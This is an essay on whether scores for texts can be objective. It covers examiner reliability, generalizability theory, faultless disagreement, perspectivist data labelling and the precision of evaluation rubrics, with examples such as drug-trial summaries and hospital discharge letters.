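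Edgeworth then considered a candidate who finishes just above a fixed line for honours. He calculated the chance that the candidate's true mark is below the line, and the chance that a different set of examiners would put the candidate below it. His calculation covers totals over many subjects, but a single paper can illustrate it. Suppose the line is 70 and an examiner awards 76. If marks scatter around the true mark in a bell curve, with the spread found for the Latin prose, and we know nothing else about the candidate, the true mark has about a 30% chance of being below 70. The chance that another examiner would award less than 70 is higher, about 35%, because the new mark would contain its own error.

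Edgeworth's arithmetic would give the same probabilities even if the prose had no merit beyond what competent examiners found in it. A realist may still take the true mark as an estimate of the prose's merit.

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed this approach into generalizability theory. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) treats it as one of the three prominent theories of measurement, alongside classical test theory and item response theory. An investigator using it must state which raters, occasions and other conditions the score should cover. The universe score is the average across all those raters, occasions and conditions. The drug-trial summary could have one universe score for cardiologists reading at their desks and another for patients reading on their phones, and neither would be more correct.

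This is the strongest form of the view, because it allows a score to be checked against something outside the rater without assuming a quality that no rater can observe. An opinion poll measures attitudes, but it can still be wrong about what voters think. In the same way, a panel of six cardiologists can be wrong about what cardiologists in general would say, and adding more cardiologists would improve the estimate.

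Statistics of this kind also require a population that someone can sample. Commentators disagree on whether Hume's true judges are real people with faults or ideal critics who never disagree. Evaluators can't recruit ideal critics, so in practice they must use people with a qualification, such as a medical degree, and hope that these people also have the traits Hume wanted.

### What a larger panel adds

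Generalizability theory also gives a formula for how much a panel's average depends on which raters happen to be on it. Suppose for simplicity that all raters are equally severe. V(text) is the variance of the universe scores, that is, how much texts differ in the average score the whole population would give them. V(rest) is the variance that comes from rater-specific judgment and chance together. For a panel of *n* raters drawn at random from the population:

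dependability = V(text) / (V(text) + V(rest)/n)

Every rater on the panel scores the same text, so averaging over *n* raters leaves V(text) unchanged but divides the variance from other influences by *n*. Dividing V(text) by the total variance of the panel averages gives the share that comes from the universe scores.

With V(text) = 4 and V(rest) = 6, a single rater has a dependability of 4/10, or 0.40. With six raters, V(rest)/n falls to 1 and the dependability rises to 4/5, or 0.80. An investigator usually estimates the two variances from a trial set of ratings and then works out how many raters the real evaluation needs. In this example, a dependability of 0.90 would take 14 raters.

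Counting differences in judges' severity as error lowers the reliability coefficient. In an example from *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, the universe scores have a variance of 0.25. The coefficient is 0.74 when only errors that can change the ranking count (error variance 0.09), and 0.68 when differences in level count too (error variance 0.12).

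The rise from 0.40 to 0.80 shows only that the average of the six raters' scores has become more stable. The correlation between any two raters is still 0.40 on average, so the rise is not evidence that they see the same quality in the texts.

Two imaginary populations show how little we can learn about the raters from the formula. In one, all readers agree about every text, and their scores differ only because of tiredness, distraction and other chance factors. Their shared view has a variance of 4 across texts, and chance adds a variance of 6.

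In the other population, chance does not affect the scores. About 82% of readers share one view and the other 18% hold exactly the opposite, so a text that the majority scores three points above the midpoint is scored three points below it by the minority. Each reader's scores have a variance of 10. The population average moves by only 0.63 points for each one-point change in the majority's scores, because the minority's scores move in the opposite direction (0.816 − 0.184 ≈ 0.63). The variance of the universe scores is therefore 0.63² × 10, or about 4, which leaves 6 for disagreement between the two groups.

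Both populations give a dependability of 0.40 for one rater and 0.80 for six. A large panel's average approaches what every reader thinks in the first population, but in the second it approaches a ranking that 18% of readers would exactly reverse, with smaller gaps between the texts than any reader thinks there should be. A defender of the universe score can accept this, since the score is defined as an average and both averages are correct. Calling the average a shared quality requires further evidence.

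Asking the same people to score the texts again would tell the two populations apart, because only the second would repeat its scores exactly. Edgeworth reported an early experiment of this kind, in which a Mrs Bryant of the North London Collegiate School marked forty geometry papers twice, some weeks apart. Her two sets of marks typically differed by 12%, after a correction for a change in her scale. The gap between different examiners of school geometry and history papers was 15%. The comparison is rough because the papers were not the same, but it suggests that much of the disagreement over such papers was due to chance.

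### Creativity as the agreement of experts

The psychologist Teresa Amabile (1982) built a research method, the consensual assessment technique, on a definition of this type, under which a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Appropriate observers are people who know the field. In early studies, judges with experience of art rated collages that children had made from identical materials.

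Amabile's procedure keeps the judgments independent. The judges work alone and see the products in different random orders. The experimenter gives them no training and no criteria for creativity, since judges taught to reward unusual colours might agree only because they followed instructions. The judges rate the products relative to one another rather than against the greatest art they know, because that standard would put every child's collage at the bottom of the scale. They also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that the researcher can check whether they are judging creativity separately from how well the products are made.

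The technique lets experimenters measure creativity without a theory of what creative things have in common. This is useful for testing whether offering children a prize changes their work. The technique produces a usable score only if the experts agree, and whether they agree more than other people do has to be tested.

Agreement across a set of collages can hide disagreement about one of them. Suppose six judges rate collages from 1 to 7. All six give one collage a 4, and another gets three 7s and three 1s, so both average 4. The judges agree that the first is middling, but on Amabile's definition the second has no settled degree of creativity, because they disagree about it.

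The definition also makes it hard to say that the experts of a period were wrong. If the agreement of current experts makes a painting good, Caravaggio's pictures became worse in the seventeenth century and better in the twentieth, although the paint had not materially changed. Hume could say that the earlier judges were prejudiced, but someone who defines quality by current agreement can say only that expert opinion changed.

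Machine-learning researchers have adopted a similar definition. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a domain creative when the worth of its products depends on the judgment of people in the field rather than on criteria fixed in advance. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts, including short stories, jokes, patents and mathematical answers. Their model of a preference combines personal taste and noise in one remainder. This is reasonable for predicting what a community will favour, but it treats a reader's lasting view of a story the same way as a mistaken click.

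### Choosing the population

Spangher and colleagues collected judgments from three kinds of judges. Gatekeepers accept or reject each text, as a conference does with papers. Expert curators choose a few winners, as a prize committee does. Communities vote or respond in large numbers, for instance by citing a paper. One paper may therefore be rejected by a conference, win no prize, and still be widely cited. On the view that a group sets the score, these verdicts don't conflict, because each reflects the judgment of a different group. Anyone who wants a single score for the paper has to choose one group or decide how to weight them.

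The choice of judges can reverse a ranking. Suppose doctors on average give discharge letter A an 8 and letter B a 5, while patients give A a 4 and B a 6. A panel with equal numbers of each prefers A, by 6 to 5.5. If only 30% of the panel are doctors, it prefers B, by 5.7 to 5.2. The letters tie when doctors make up 40% of the panel. Recruiting a thousand more raters would make the four averages more precise, but the hospital would still have to decide what proportion of the panel should be doctors.

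Examination boards have to decide whose judgment counts when they set "definitive marks", the marks they treat as correct. Depending on the exam, these come from a principal examiner or a team of senior examiners. In *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, researchers at Cambridge Assessment proposed a way to test whether the principal examiner deserves this authority. If that examiner's marks are better, they should predict students' wider achievement at least as well as the pooled marks of several less experienced examiners.

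A test like this can show that judges don't deserve their authority, because it compares their verdicts with something else. But it replaces the choice of judges with the choice of what their verdicts should predict. A student's wider achievement may be a good standard for a history exam but a poor one for a poetry exam, since a gifted writer might do badly in everything else.

Evaluators must also decide whether a language model can belong to the population of judges. A forum essay, *The Algorithmic Eye*, proposes language models as Hume's true judges because their training data spans centuries, cultures and genres. Such training resembles practice and comparison on a scale no person could match. But Hume's standard rests on how people respond when their faculties are sound, so on his view a model's score would be at best a prediction of the human verdict. An evaluator who counts the model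 as a judge changes both the population and the score that the panel is trying to estimate.

The purpose of a text can justify the choice of judges. A hospital, for example, has a good reason to ask family doctors to rate its discharge letters, because those doctors will act on the letters. The hospital needs this reason before it can collect any ratings.

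## The view that there are only the judgments of particular raters

Sceptics hold that a score belongs to a text and a rater together, much as comfort depends on both a shoe and a foot. They may accept a hospital's reason for asking family doctors to rate its discharge letters and still deny that the doctors' average is the correct score. On their view, if two doctors read a letter equally carefully and give it an 8 and a 4, both can be right, so an evaluator should measure each rater's judgment *v* rather than average across raters.

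Anyone who holds this view has to explain why two people who score a text differently usually think they disagree. If both are right, it is not obvious what they disagree about. Philosophers have studied this puzzle mostly through examples from food and art.

### Contradiction without a mistake

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In one example, Olivia believes Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes Picasso is better. Both know the paintings and have thought about the question. Each may have the view she ought to have, so changing it would be a mistake.

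A short argument seems to show that faultless disagreement is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken either way. The argument doesn't depend on the subject, so it appears to apply to every disagreement.

Realists accept this conclusion. Kölbel objects that they must then explain why we treat some disputes differently from others. People who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that someone has miscounted, but people who disagree about whether sardines are tasty don't look for an error. Some realists reply that both sides may have reasoned perfectly even though one holds a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a method hardly seems flawless if it leads a fully informed person to a falsehood. But Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement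 and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the kind of faultless disagreement we find in matters of taste is compatible with realism.

Contextualists answer the argument by denying that Olivia and Felicity contradict each other. On their view, "Matisse is better" means roughly "Matisse is better by my standard", so both women can be right. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, calls the problem with this view "lost disagreement". If I say "My name is John" and you say "My name is not John", we don't disagree, and on the contextualist account Olivia and Felicity don't either.

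Kölbel adds an argument about changes of mind. Suppose a reader believes on Monday that a story is good and that she likes it. She rereads it on Tuesday and no longer thinks it is good. She will now say that her belief that the story was good was false, but her belief that she liked it was true. If "good" just meant "I like it", she couldn't say this, since the two beliefs would have been the same.

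One contextualist reply is that people in a conversation share a standard, so "good" means good by *our* standard and they can disagree about what meets it. MacFarlane answers that people can disagree without being in a conversation. At the age of ten he thought fish sticks were delicious, and he now denies it, so he disagrees with his younger self even though the two aren't talking to each other. The same difficulty arises for raters who score texts alone and never meet.

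The philosopher Dan Zeman surveys three kinds of reply to the charge that contextualism can't account for disagreement. Some deny that the people in certain examples really disagree, some explain the disagreement as a clash of attitudes, and the rest locate it in how people use language rather than in what their sentences mean. *Disagreeing in context* (Marques 2015) also defends contextualism against this charge. The appeal to attitudes suits editorial decisions well. If one editor wants to print a summary and another wants to reject it, each may describe her own standard correctly, but they can't both get what they want.

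### Whose standard decides

Relativists accept that people who disagree contradict each other, but reject the assumption that a proposition is simply true or false. Kölbel holds that a proposition is true or false from a perspective, and that a person makes a mistake by believing something that is not true from their own perspective. Olivia and Felicity believe contradictory things, but what each believes is true from her perspective.

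MacFarlane doesn't think this is enough for real disagreement. Suppose you say at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and I deny it at 3 p.m. In one sense I reject what you accepted, since neither of us named a time. But your claim was about 2 p.m. and mine about 3 p.m., so both can be accurate and we don't disagree. If the accuracy of Olivia's claim depends only on Olivia's taste, and the accuracy of Felicity's only on Felicity's, their case is similar.

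On MacFarlane's own account, whether a claim is accurate depends on the standard of whoever is assessing it. When Olivia assesses the two claims, hers is accurate and Felicity's is not, and theverdicts are reversed when Felicity assesses them. A third person would use their own standard. The two claims are not both accurate from any standpoint, which is why MacFarlane counts this as disagreement.

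MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, a reply to critics, explains what difference this makes in practice. A speaker should assert only what is accurate by her present standard, and should also withdraw earlier assertions that her present standard makes inaccurate. The three theories therefore treat an old verdict differently once a reader's taste has changed:

| | What "this story is good" means | Whose standard decides | The old verdict |
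|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | It is good by my standard | The speaker's at the time | Stands |
| Kölbel's relativism | It is good | The speaker's at the time | Stands |
| MacFarlane's relativism | It is good | The assessor's | The speaker should withdraw it |

MacFarlane's critics Baghramian and Coliva ask why two people should go on arguing once each sees that the other is right by their own standard. He replies that they may well stop arguing, but that this doesn't end the disagreement, just as someone can stop arguing with a neighbour about climate change and still think the neighbour is wrong. Each person can accept that the other was entitled to make the claim and still call it inaccurate. He also thinks discussion can change tastes by drawing attention to a thing's features.

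None of these theories gives someone collecting scores a neutral standpoint from which the 8 or the 4 is the correct score for the drug-trial summary. An evaluator who says the 8 is right is either describing a standard or acting as one more rater.

### Kant's demand for agreement

The way people talk about beauty is evidence against a purely private view. Immanuel Kant, in *On the Aesthetic Taste*, an excerpt from his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), contrasts the beautiful with the pleasant. A man who says that Canary wine is pleasant will readily accept the correction that it is pleasant *to him*. But he would be laughable if he defended a poem as beautiful *for him*, because in calling it beautiful he claims to judge for everyone. He demands that others agree, rather than predicting it from their past agreement, and he finds fault with their taste if they don't.

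Kant thinks we demand that others agree with our judgments of beauty because these judgments are disinterested, meaning that the pleasure doesn't depend on wanting or needing the thing. Someone who finds no private reason for his pleasure in a poem supposes that the pleasure comes from something he shares with other people.

This doesn't support counting votes. *Kant's Critique of Judgement* later describes a young poet who believes his poem is beautiful although his friends and the public do not. He may change the poem to win applause, but their opinion doesn't change his. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, he changes his mind on his own. Similarly, praise from a hundred people can't make a reader find a poem beautiful. It may make him wonder whether he has read enough poetry to judge, which is a reason to look again but doesn't prove he was wrong. Surveys tell us how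 people judge, not how they ought to, so Kant's objection applies to any average of raters' judgments.

Contextualists have the most trouble explaining these observations, since they put "for me" back into the meaning of the verdict. Relativists can leave it out, but they still have to explain the demand that others agree. MacFarlane suggests that we contradict one another about taste because disagreement is uncomfortable and pushes people towards shared standards. We benefit from sharing standards, for example when our friends come to find our jokes funny. This would explain why people press others to agree, but not show that the others ought to. Kant's stronger claim holds only if human minds are alike in the relevant way, which the demand alone doesn't establish.

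Kant also separates the pleasant and the beautiful from the good, which we judge by knowing what sort of thing an object ought to be. For Kant, as for Geach, a judgment that something is good can be valid for everyone. A nurse might enjoy a summary's brisk style, admire how it is put together, and find that it omits the dose. Kant would count these as three judgments that differ in the agreement she can demand from others, but a single score out of 10 would combine them.

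### Keeping every label

Researchers who label data for machine learning reached a similar position from practical experience. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduces the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. She avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the conflicting views can't all hold. In one of her examples, the question "Everything ok?" gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which one annotator may reasonably take as a yes and another as a no. Plank distinguishes this variation from errors, such as those caused by inattention.

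Her term covers more than taste. Labels can vary because a text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people hold different opinions, or several answers are correct. Only differences of opinion resemble the dispute between Olivia and Felicity. When one person labels a picture "painting" and another labels it "bird", the easiest solution is to let them choose both.

Perspectivism is the view that stable differences between raters are information to keep. Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect labels from many people but combine them into one, for instance by a weighted vote or a discussion. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train and test a model. If three readers call a summary good and two call it poor, a developer could include it in the training data five times, labeled good three times and poor twice.

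A realist can be a weak perspectivist, since asking more people is a sensible way to find the correct answer. Strong perspectivism is also compatible with there being a correct answer. Basile and colleagues recommend it for some medical diagnoses, where a patient either has the disease or doesn't, partly because the pattern of doctors' opinions can show which cases are difficult. They also want to protect minority views from a majority that presents its opinion as objective. The sceptic about text quality makes the further claim that some judgments have no correct answer apart from the labels raters give.

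*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) examines several assumptions behind the older practice of merging raters' labels. One is that a rater who differs from the rest must be biased. The paper points out that "bias" can mean statistical distance from the average or prejudice against people, and that the first is not evidence of the second. Suppose nine raters give a leaflet on diabetes an 8, and a tenth, who has diabetes, gives it a 3 because nobody working shifts could follow its meal advice. Her score is 4.5 points below the average of 7.5, but she may be the only rater who has noticed the problem.

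Another assumption is that raters need little context. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the same material either as a question of fact or as a possible breach of a rule. For example, they might judge whether an outfit matches a description or whether it breaks a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that a rule had been broken than that the prohibited features were present. Raters who don't know what their scores are for will guess, and some of the apparent variation in taste may come from different guesses.

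### Can a group stand for its members?

Many perspectivist studies record raters' race, gender, age or education and compare the groups. Fleisig and colleagues think it matters that people of different backgrounds are heard, but they find that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement. In one hate speech study they cite, gender, age, education and sexual orientation did not individually predict raters' labels effectively. Another study found no significant gender differences across several tasks. In their own earlier work, race helped predict hate speech labels, but gender and education did not. Raters' use of social media and whether they thought toxic content online was a problem helped a great deal.

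These results concern offensive language more than the quality of stories or summaries, for which other characteristics may matter. But grouping readers also has a problem in principle. If the average of all readers can misrepresent a particular reader, so can the average of all women over sixty, who may disagree with each other as much as readers in general do.

Demographic groups can still be useful for deciding whom to recruit. A panel of only young people may contain nobody who struggles with small print. On the sceptic's view, however, an older reader adds only her own judgment and does not speak for everyone her age.

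### Mistakes by a rater's own standard

Some ratings are plainly wrong, such as those from a reader who skipped half the text or thought 10 was the worst score. This may seem impossible if each rater's judgment is final.

Kölbel's definition leaves room for such mistakes, because it requires only that some disagreements are faultless. In another of his examples, Bob thinks that Grace Kelly was prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, but only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. He could correct this by looking at a photograph, without adopting anyone else's taste. A rating is likewise an error if the rater would withdraw it after reading the text properly, understanding the instructions and learning the relevant facts. The reader's initial score of 8 for the drug-trial summary was such an error, because she lowered it to 3 when she learned that the summary had swapped the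 drug and the placebo.

Asking raters for their reasons can reveal that they misread the scale, which repeating the rating won't do. Researchers have tried collecting an explanation with each label and then running a second round to judge whether the labels are valid. Fleisig and colleagues also describe control items, which are texts so clear-cut that nobody could reasonably disagree about them. Someone who rates a summary just as highly when its words are shuffled is probably not reading it. Failing such a test is a reason to discard a rater's scores, but having an unusual opinion of a competent story is not.

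We can't infer from the amount of variation how much of it is error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes a circularity in the usual reasoning. People conclude that a task is subjective because the labels vary, and then treat the variation as meaningful because the task is subjective.

The conditions for a "considered view" need limits. If a rater must also have read widely, be free of prejudice and have a delicate ear, her considered view is that of Hume's true judge, and a select group is again setting the score. To keep the score based on the individual's own judgment, the evaluator can impose only conditions that the rater would accept as improving that judgment.

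A considered view also cannot settle questions of fact. A reader may study the trial report for a week and still believe that the drug lowered mortality when it did not. Kölbel deals with this by distinguishing subjects on which the rules of our concepts require people to agree, such as the number of chairs in a room, from subjects on which the rules allow disagreement. The sceptic therefore needs to separate the factual parts of a score from the rest, and "overall quality" usually includes both.

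### Comparing systems without a correct score

Developers want to know which of two systems writes better. If no text has a correct score, they seem to have no way to find out.

People who hold this view can still find out what readers prefer. If 60 of 100 readers prefer system A's summaries to system B's, that is a fact about those readers, and someone who reports 70 is wrong. It doesn't follow that A is better for the other 40. An overall percentage can also hide differences between readers. Suppose each of the 100 readers compares ten pairs of summaries, and A wins 600 of the 1,000 comparisons. Every reader may have preferred A six times out of ten, or 60 readers may have preferred A every time while 40 preferred B every time. In the second case, a developer could satisfy everyone by offering both systems.

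Fleisig and colleagues warn that such personalisation still leaves developers with hard choices. A reader who believes a false rumour may prefer a system that confirms it, and the developer must then decide whether to provide one.

With three systems, there may be no overall favourite. Suppose one reader ranks them A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking. A developer who wants one must choose a rule for combining preferences, as the designers of voting systems do.

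Keeping individual labels also changes how researchers test a model that predicts them. Plank found that most papers on learning from human label variation still checked their models against a single label per item. Suppose 60% of readers call a story good and 40% call it poor. One model gives "good" a probability of 99%, and another gives it 60%. Both predict the majority label, so both score as correct on the usual test. Cross-entropy, one of the alternatives Plank lists, compares the predicted probabilities with the shares of readers, and lower is better. It is about 1.85 for the first model and 0.67 for the second, whose probabilities match the readers' split.

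### How stable must a view be?

Gruber and colleagues note that labels also vary within the same annotator. A reader may give a story a 7 on Tuesday and a 5 on Friday. A realist can use this against the sceptic. If an average over people is not a real score because people differ, then an average of one person's ratings on different days should not be a real score either. That would leave only one reader's judgment at one moment, which is no use later.

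The sceptic can answer that a person can decide between her own scores in a way that a crowd cannot. If the reader is shown the 7 and the 5, she may say that she was tired on Friday and stands by the 7. Or she may say that she noticed on Friday how contrived the ending was, so the 5 replaces the 7, much as Kant's poet abandoned his early opinion. If she can give no reason for either score, their average is a fair estimate of a vague view. She may also have had no view until someone asked, which she could report if "unsure" were an option.

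How stable a view must be depends on what an evaluator wants to do with it. Suppose two readers' scores each vary randomly by about 1 point from day to day. If each reader scores a summary once, the gap between their scores will vary by about 1.4 points (√2). A difference between 8 and 4 is then very unlikely to be chance, but a difference between 7 and 6 may well be. Averaging sixteen scores from each reader would reduce the variation in the gap to about 0.35 points, but people read a summary differently once they have read it many times. They also remember their earlier scores and may repeat them to be consistent, which makes their views look more stable than they are.

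### Being outnumbered

On this view, nobody may call a rating wrong just because few people share it. But evaluators often discard raters who frequently differ from the majority, and Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. If eight of ten raters like ornate prose and two consistently dislike it, discarding the two leaves a panel whose perfect agreement is only a result of the filtering.

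*Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* argues that this kind of tolerance has a drawback, because a faultless disagreement can never make it rational to require either side to reconsider, while ordinary disagreements sometimes do. A rater who learns that eight colleagues reached a different total for a restaurant bill has good reason to add it up again, but learning that they like ornate prose gives her reason to reconsider only if their reaction suggests that she missed something in the text. She seldom knows in advance which kind of disagreement she is in, so she has reason to reread the text even if she ends up keeping her score.

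On this view, people may still act on what a majority prefers. A hospital that can print only one version of a leaflet may choose the one that 80% of patients prefer, because it will suit more people. But the hospital would be wrong to tell the other 20% that they have misjudged the leaflet, unless it can point to something they overlooked.

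## The view that only precise questions have objective answers

When a hospital can show patients what they overlooked in a leaflet, it is usually something definite, such as a missing dose or a wrong date. The fourth view holds that only definite points like these are objective in a score. Narrower questions about a text have a single answer, but "How good is this text?" does not, and a score is objective when an evaluator builds it from the answers to the narrower questions.

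Many rubrics follow this reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three kinds. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgment, and an analytic rubric produces a score for each dimension, such as clarity or coverage. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions, so the rater decides whether a text meets each criterion rather than how well it does. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, uses atomic rubrics.

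### When a question is precise enough

A yes-or-no question can be imprecise, as "Is it good?" shows. The table lists five proposed conditions for precision, each with a question about a hospital discharge letter that fails it and a possible way to fix the question.

| Condition | A question that fails | A repair |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is in the text or a named source | Does the letter list the patient's drugs? | Does it list every drug on the attached pharmacy record? |
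| Key terms have a rule for borderline cases | Is the letter short? | Is the main text at most 300 words long? |
| The options cover every case and don't overlap | Are the doses in milligrams or in tablets? | The same question, with "both" and "neither" added |
| The standard of comparison is fixed | Is the letter more detailed? | Does it report more test results than the patient's previous letter? |
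| No word depends on the rater's values | Does the letter leave out unnecessary detail? | Does it leave out the patient's occupation? |

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) has a stricter version of the first condition, that a rater should never have to search for the answer. It rejects the criterion that a response names one of the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics, but accepts it once the criterion lists all three. A hospital's criterion can simply name the pharmacy record as its source, because the raters can open it. But if the record omits a drug, a letter that copies the record still earns a yes.

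An automated judge may not notice when a criterion fails this condition. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) damaged expert-written rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. In 60 of the rubrics, they rewrote criteria so that raters had no firm basis for checking them, and the model never identified this fault.

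Definitions help with some unclear words more than others. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, and an author can say which. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no particular height at which it starts to apply. A cutoff removes the vagueness, but the exact figure is usually arbitrary. For example, a letter with a 300-word limit doesn't become worse just by running to 301 words.

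Value words are harder to repair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric that OpenAI wrote for detecting political bias, in which a judge model must apply phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People with different politics apply these phrases differently, and anyone who defines them takes a side. The repair in the table has the same drawback. It replaces the rater's opinion about which details are unnecessary with the rubric author's opinion that a patient's occupation is unnecessary. That opinion is doubtful if the patient is a roofer with dizzy spells.

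Raters also need a way to report that they can't tell. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes rubric-scoring software with a "cannot assess" option. Without that option, a rater who has only half the letter must guess.

### From "Is it good?" to a list of drugs

Three questions about the same discharge letter show how the doubt shrinks as questions become more precise.

The question "Is it good?" meets only one of the five conditions, that its options are in order. As Geach argued, the noun "discharge letter" supplies part of the standard for "good", but a family doctor, a patient and the hospital's lawyer still want different things from the letter.

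"Is it clear?" is narrower, because the rater no longer has to weigh clarity against completeness. But a sentence full of abbreviations may be clear to a doctor and meaningless to the patient, and the question doesn't specify which reader counts or how to score a letter with one clear paragraph and one obscure one. The hospital could ask instead whether nine out of ten family doctors can state every dose after one reading. That question has a definite answer, but a rater can't find it by studying the letter. Someone has to test doctors and cite the results.

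The question "Does it state the dose of every drug on the attached list?" is much more precise. Suppose the list has six drugs, and the letter states five of the doses plainly, but the sixth entry reads "amlodipine, as before". One rater answers yes, because the family doctor prescribed the amlodipine and has the dose on file. Another answers no, because the letter doesn't give the amlodipine dose. They agree about what the letter says and disagree only about what counts as stating a dose.

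The hospital could rule that a letter states a dose only if it gives an amount and a unit. "As before" would then fail, but so would "apply thinly", a normal instruction for a steroid cream. The hospital could add an exception for creams. Or it could count a dose as stated if a doctor with only this letter could prescribe the drug correctly. This test fits the purpose of the letter better, but it brings back some of the judgment that the rule was meant to remove.

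The last question still involves a choice, but the disagreement is now about one phrase, and a single decision can settle it for all later letters. If the hospital decides that "as before" isn't acceptable, a rater who passes it has made a mistake, whatever that rater's tastes. A yes doesn't mean that the doses are right. Checking them takes a separate question and a source to compare them against.

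### Cases that no definition foresees

The hospital may be unable to remove every doubtful case by adding exceptions. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that this is impossible for most words that describe the world, because they have what he called open texture. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a word has open texture if there could be an object that it neither definitely applies to nor definitely doesn't, given how people have used the word and all the facts about the object.

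Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door by seeing the animal, patting it and making it purr. If it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, we could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and our past use of "cat" does not determine which is correct.

He distinguishes this from vagueness, which more accurate rules can remove. "Gold" isn't vague in practice, but a metal might one day pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would answer that "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of our samples, and that scientists can discover whether the new metal does. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this. The answer is little help with "dose", because medical practice determines what counts as stating a dose, and there is no hidden nature for scientists to discover.

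Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when something people took for granted stops being true. Their example, from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, is "mother". Once one woman can supply the egg and another can carry the child, there is little point in asking which is the real mother. "Dose" can have a similar problem. The question about the letter rests on the assumption that someone fixes the amount in advance, but some insulin pumps adjust the amount every few minutes according to the patient's blood sugar. A letter that gives the pump's settings neither clearly states a dose nor clearly omits one.

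People can settle such a case by choosing an answer, giving the word two senses, or coining a term such as "gestational mother". The hospital can add a line about pumps. Open texture is therefore a fairly mild limit on the view. It means that no rubric, however carefully written, can guarantee an answer for every future text, but it leaves ordinary cases clear. The possibility of a gigantic cat doesn't make it doubtful whether an ordinary tabby is a cat, and the pump doesn't make it doubtful whether "ramipril 5 mg once daily" states a dose.

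*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The difference matters to raters. If a page of the letter is missing, the dose may well have been on it, so the rater should answer "cannot assess". A rater who has read every word about the insulin pump has the information but still lacks a rule for deciding the question.

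An automated judge's confident verdict may hide either problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an American insurance case that turned on whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, one of the judges in the case, consulted ChatGPT, which gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a content-moderation system that uses such inconsistency. A model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case, and if the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people who write the policy. A hospital could use this method to find the letters for which its rubric needs another line.

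### Words that no checklist captures

Some words can't be applied by checklist, even in ordinary cases. In *Aesthetic Concepts*, the philosopher Sibley (1959) examined words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "moving", which require taste or sensitivity to apply. He argued that no description in other terms can guarantee that one of these words applies.

He compares them with words that follow conditions with varying strictness. A figure with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but skill at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, never against it, and enough facts of this kind leave no doubt that the word applies. Even "contract" follows conditions, since offer and acceptance may be enough to make one if there is no fraud or duress to invalidate it.

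"Delicate" works differently, because the features typical of delicate things are also typical of insipid ones. A vase that is pale, slim and gently curved may turn out to be insipid. Similarly, a regular metre gives one poem strength and makes another monotonous. Sibley does accept that some conditions rule a word out. For example, a picture that consists only of a few pale bars can't be gaudy. A rubric might therefore show that a story isn't graceful, but no number of yes answers could establish that it is.

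Sibley imagines a man who lacks this sensitivity and works out rules from what other people call delicate. He often gives the right answer, but he is guessing. A slight change in an object may lead him to the wrong answer, and people could easily deceive him about whether something is delicate. A rubric that predicts critics' verdicts on stories is in much the same position. Its predictions may be good enough for sorting a thousand stories, but they could fail once writers, or models in training, adapt their stories to the rubric.

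Chen and colleagues report a proof that, for any finite rubric, some possible standard of quality has no correlation with the rubric's scores. This is a reason not to expect one fixed rubric to suit every kind of text. It is weak evidence against any particular rubric, because the proof doesn't show that anyone holds the uncorrelated standard.

Someone who thinks only precise questions have objective answers can accept Sibley's argument and conclude that "Is it graceful?" has no objective answer. But Sibley treats taste as an ability to notice things, and he thinks people with good eyesight and normal intelligence can fail to see that something is graceful. Critics defend their judgments by pointing to features until other people see what they saw. On his account, a word can apply correctly even though nobody can state the conditions for applying it.

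The summary with shuffled words is a simpler counterexample. "Which is better?" doesn't specify a reader, purpose or criterion, yet hardly anyone would doubt that the original is better. So it seems too strong to say that only precise questions have objective answers. A defender can reply that the original is the answer to every precise version of the question anyone would think to ask, so the vagueness of "better" doesn't matter. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help when each text has strengths the other lacks.

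### Undisputed answers and a disputed ranking

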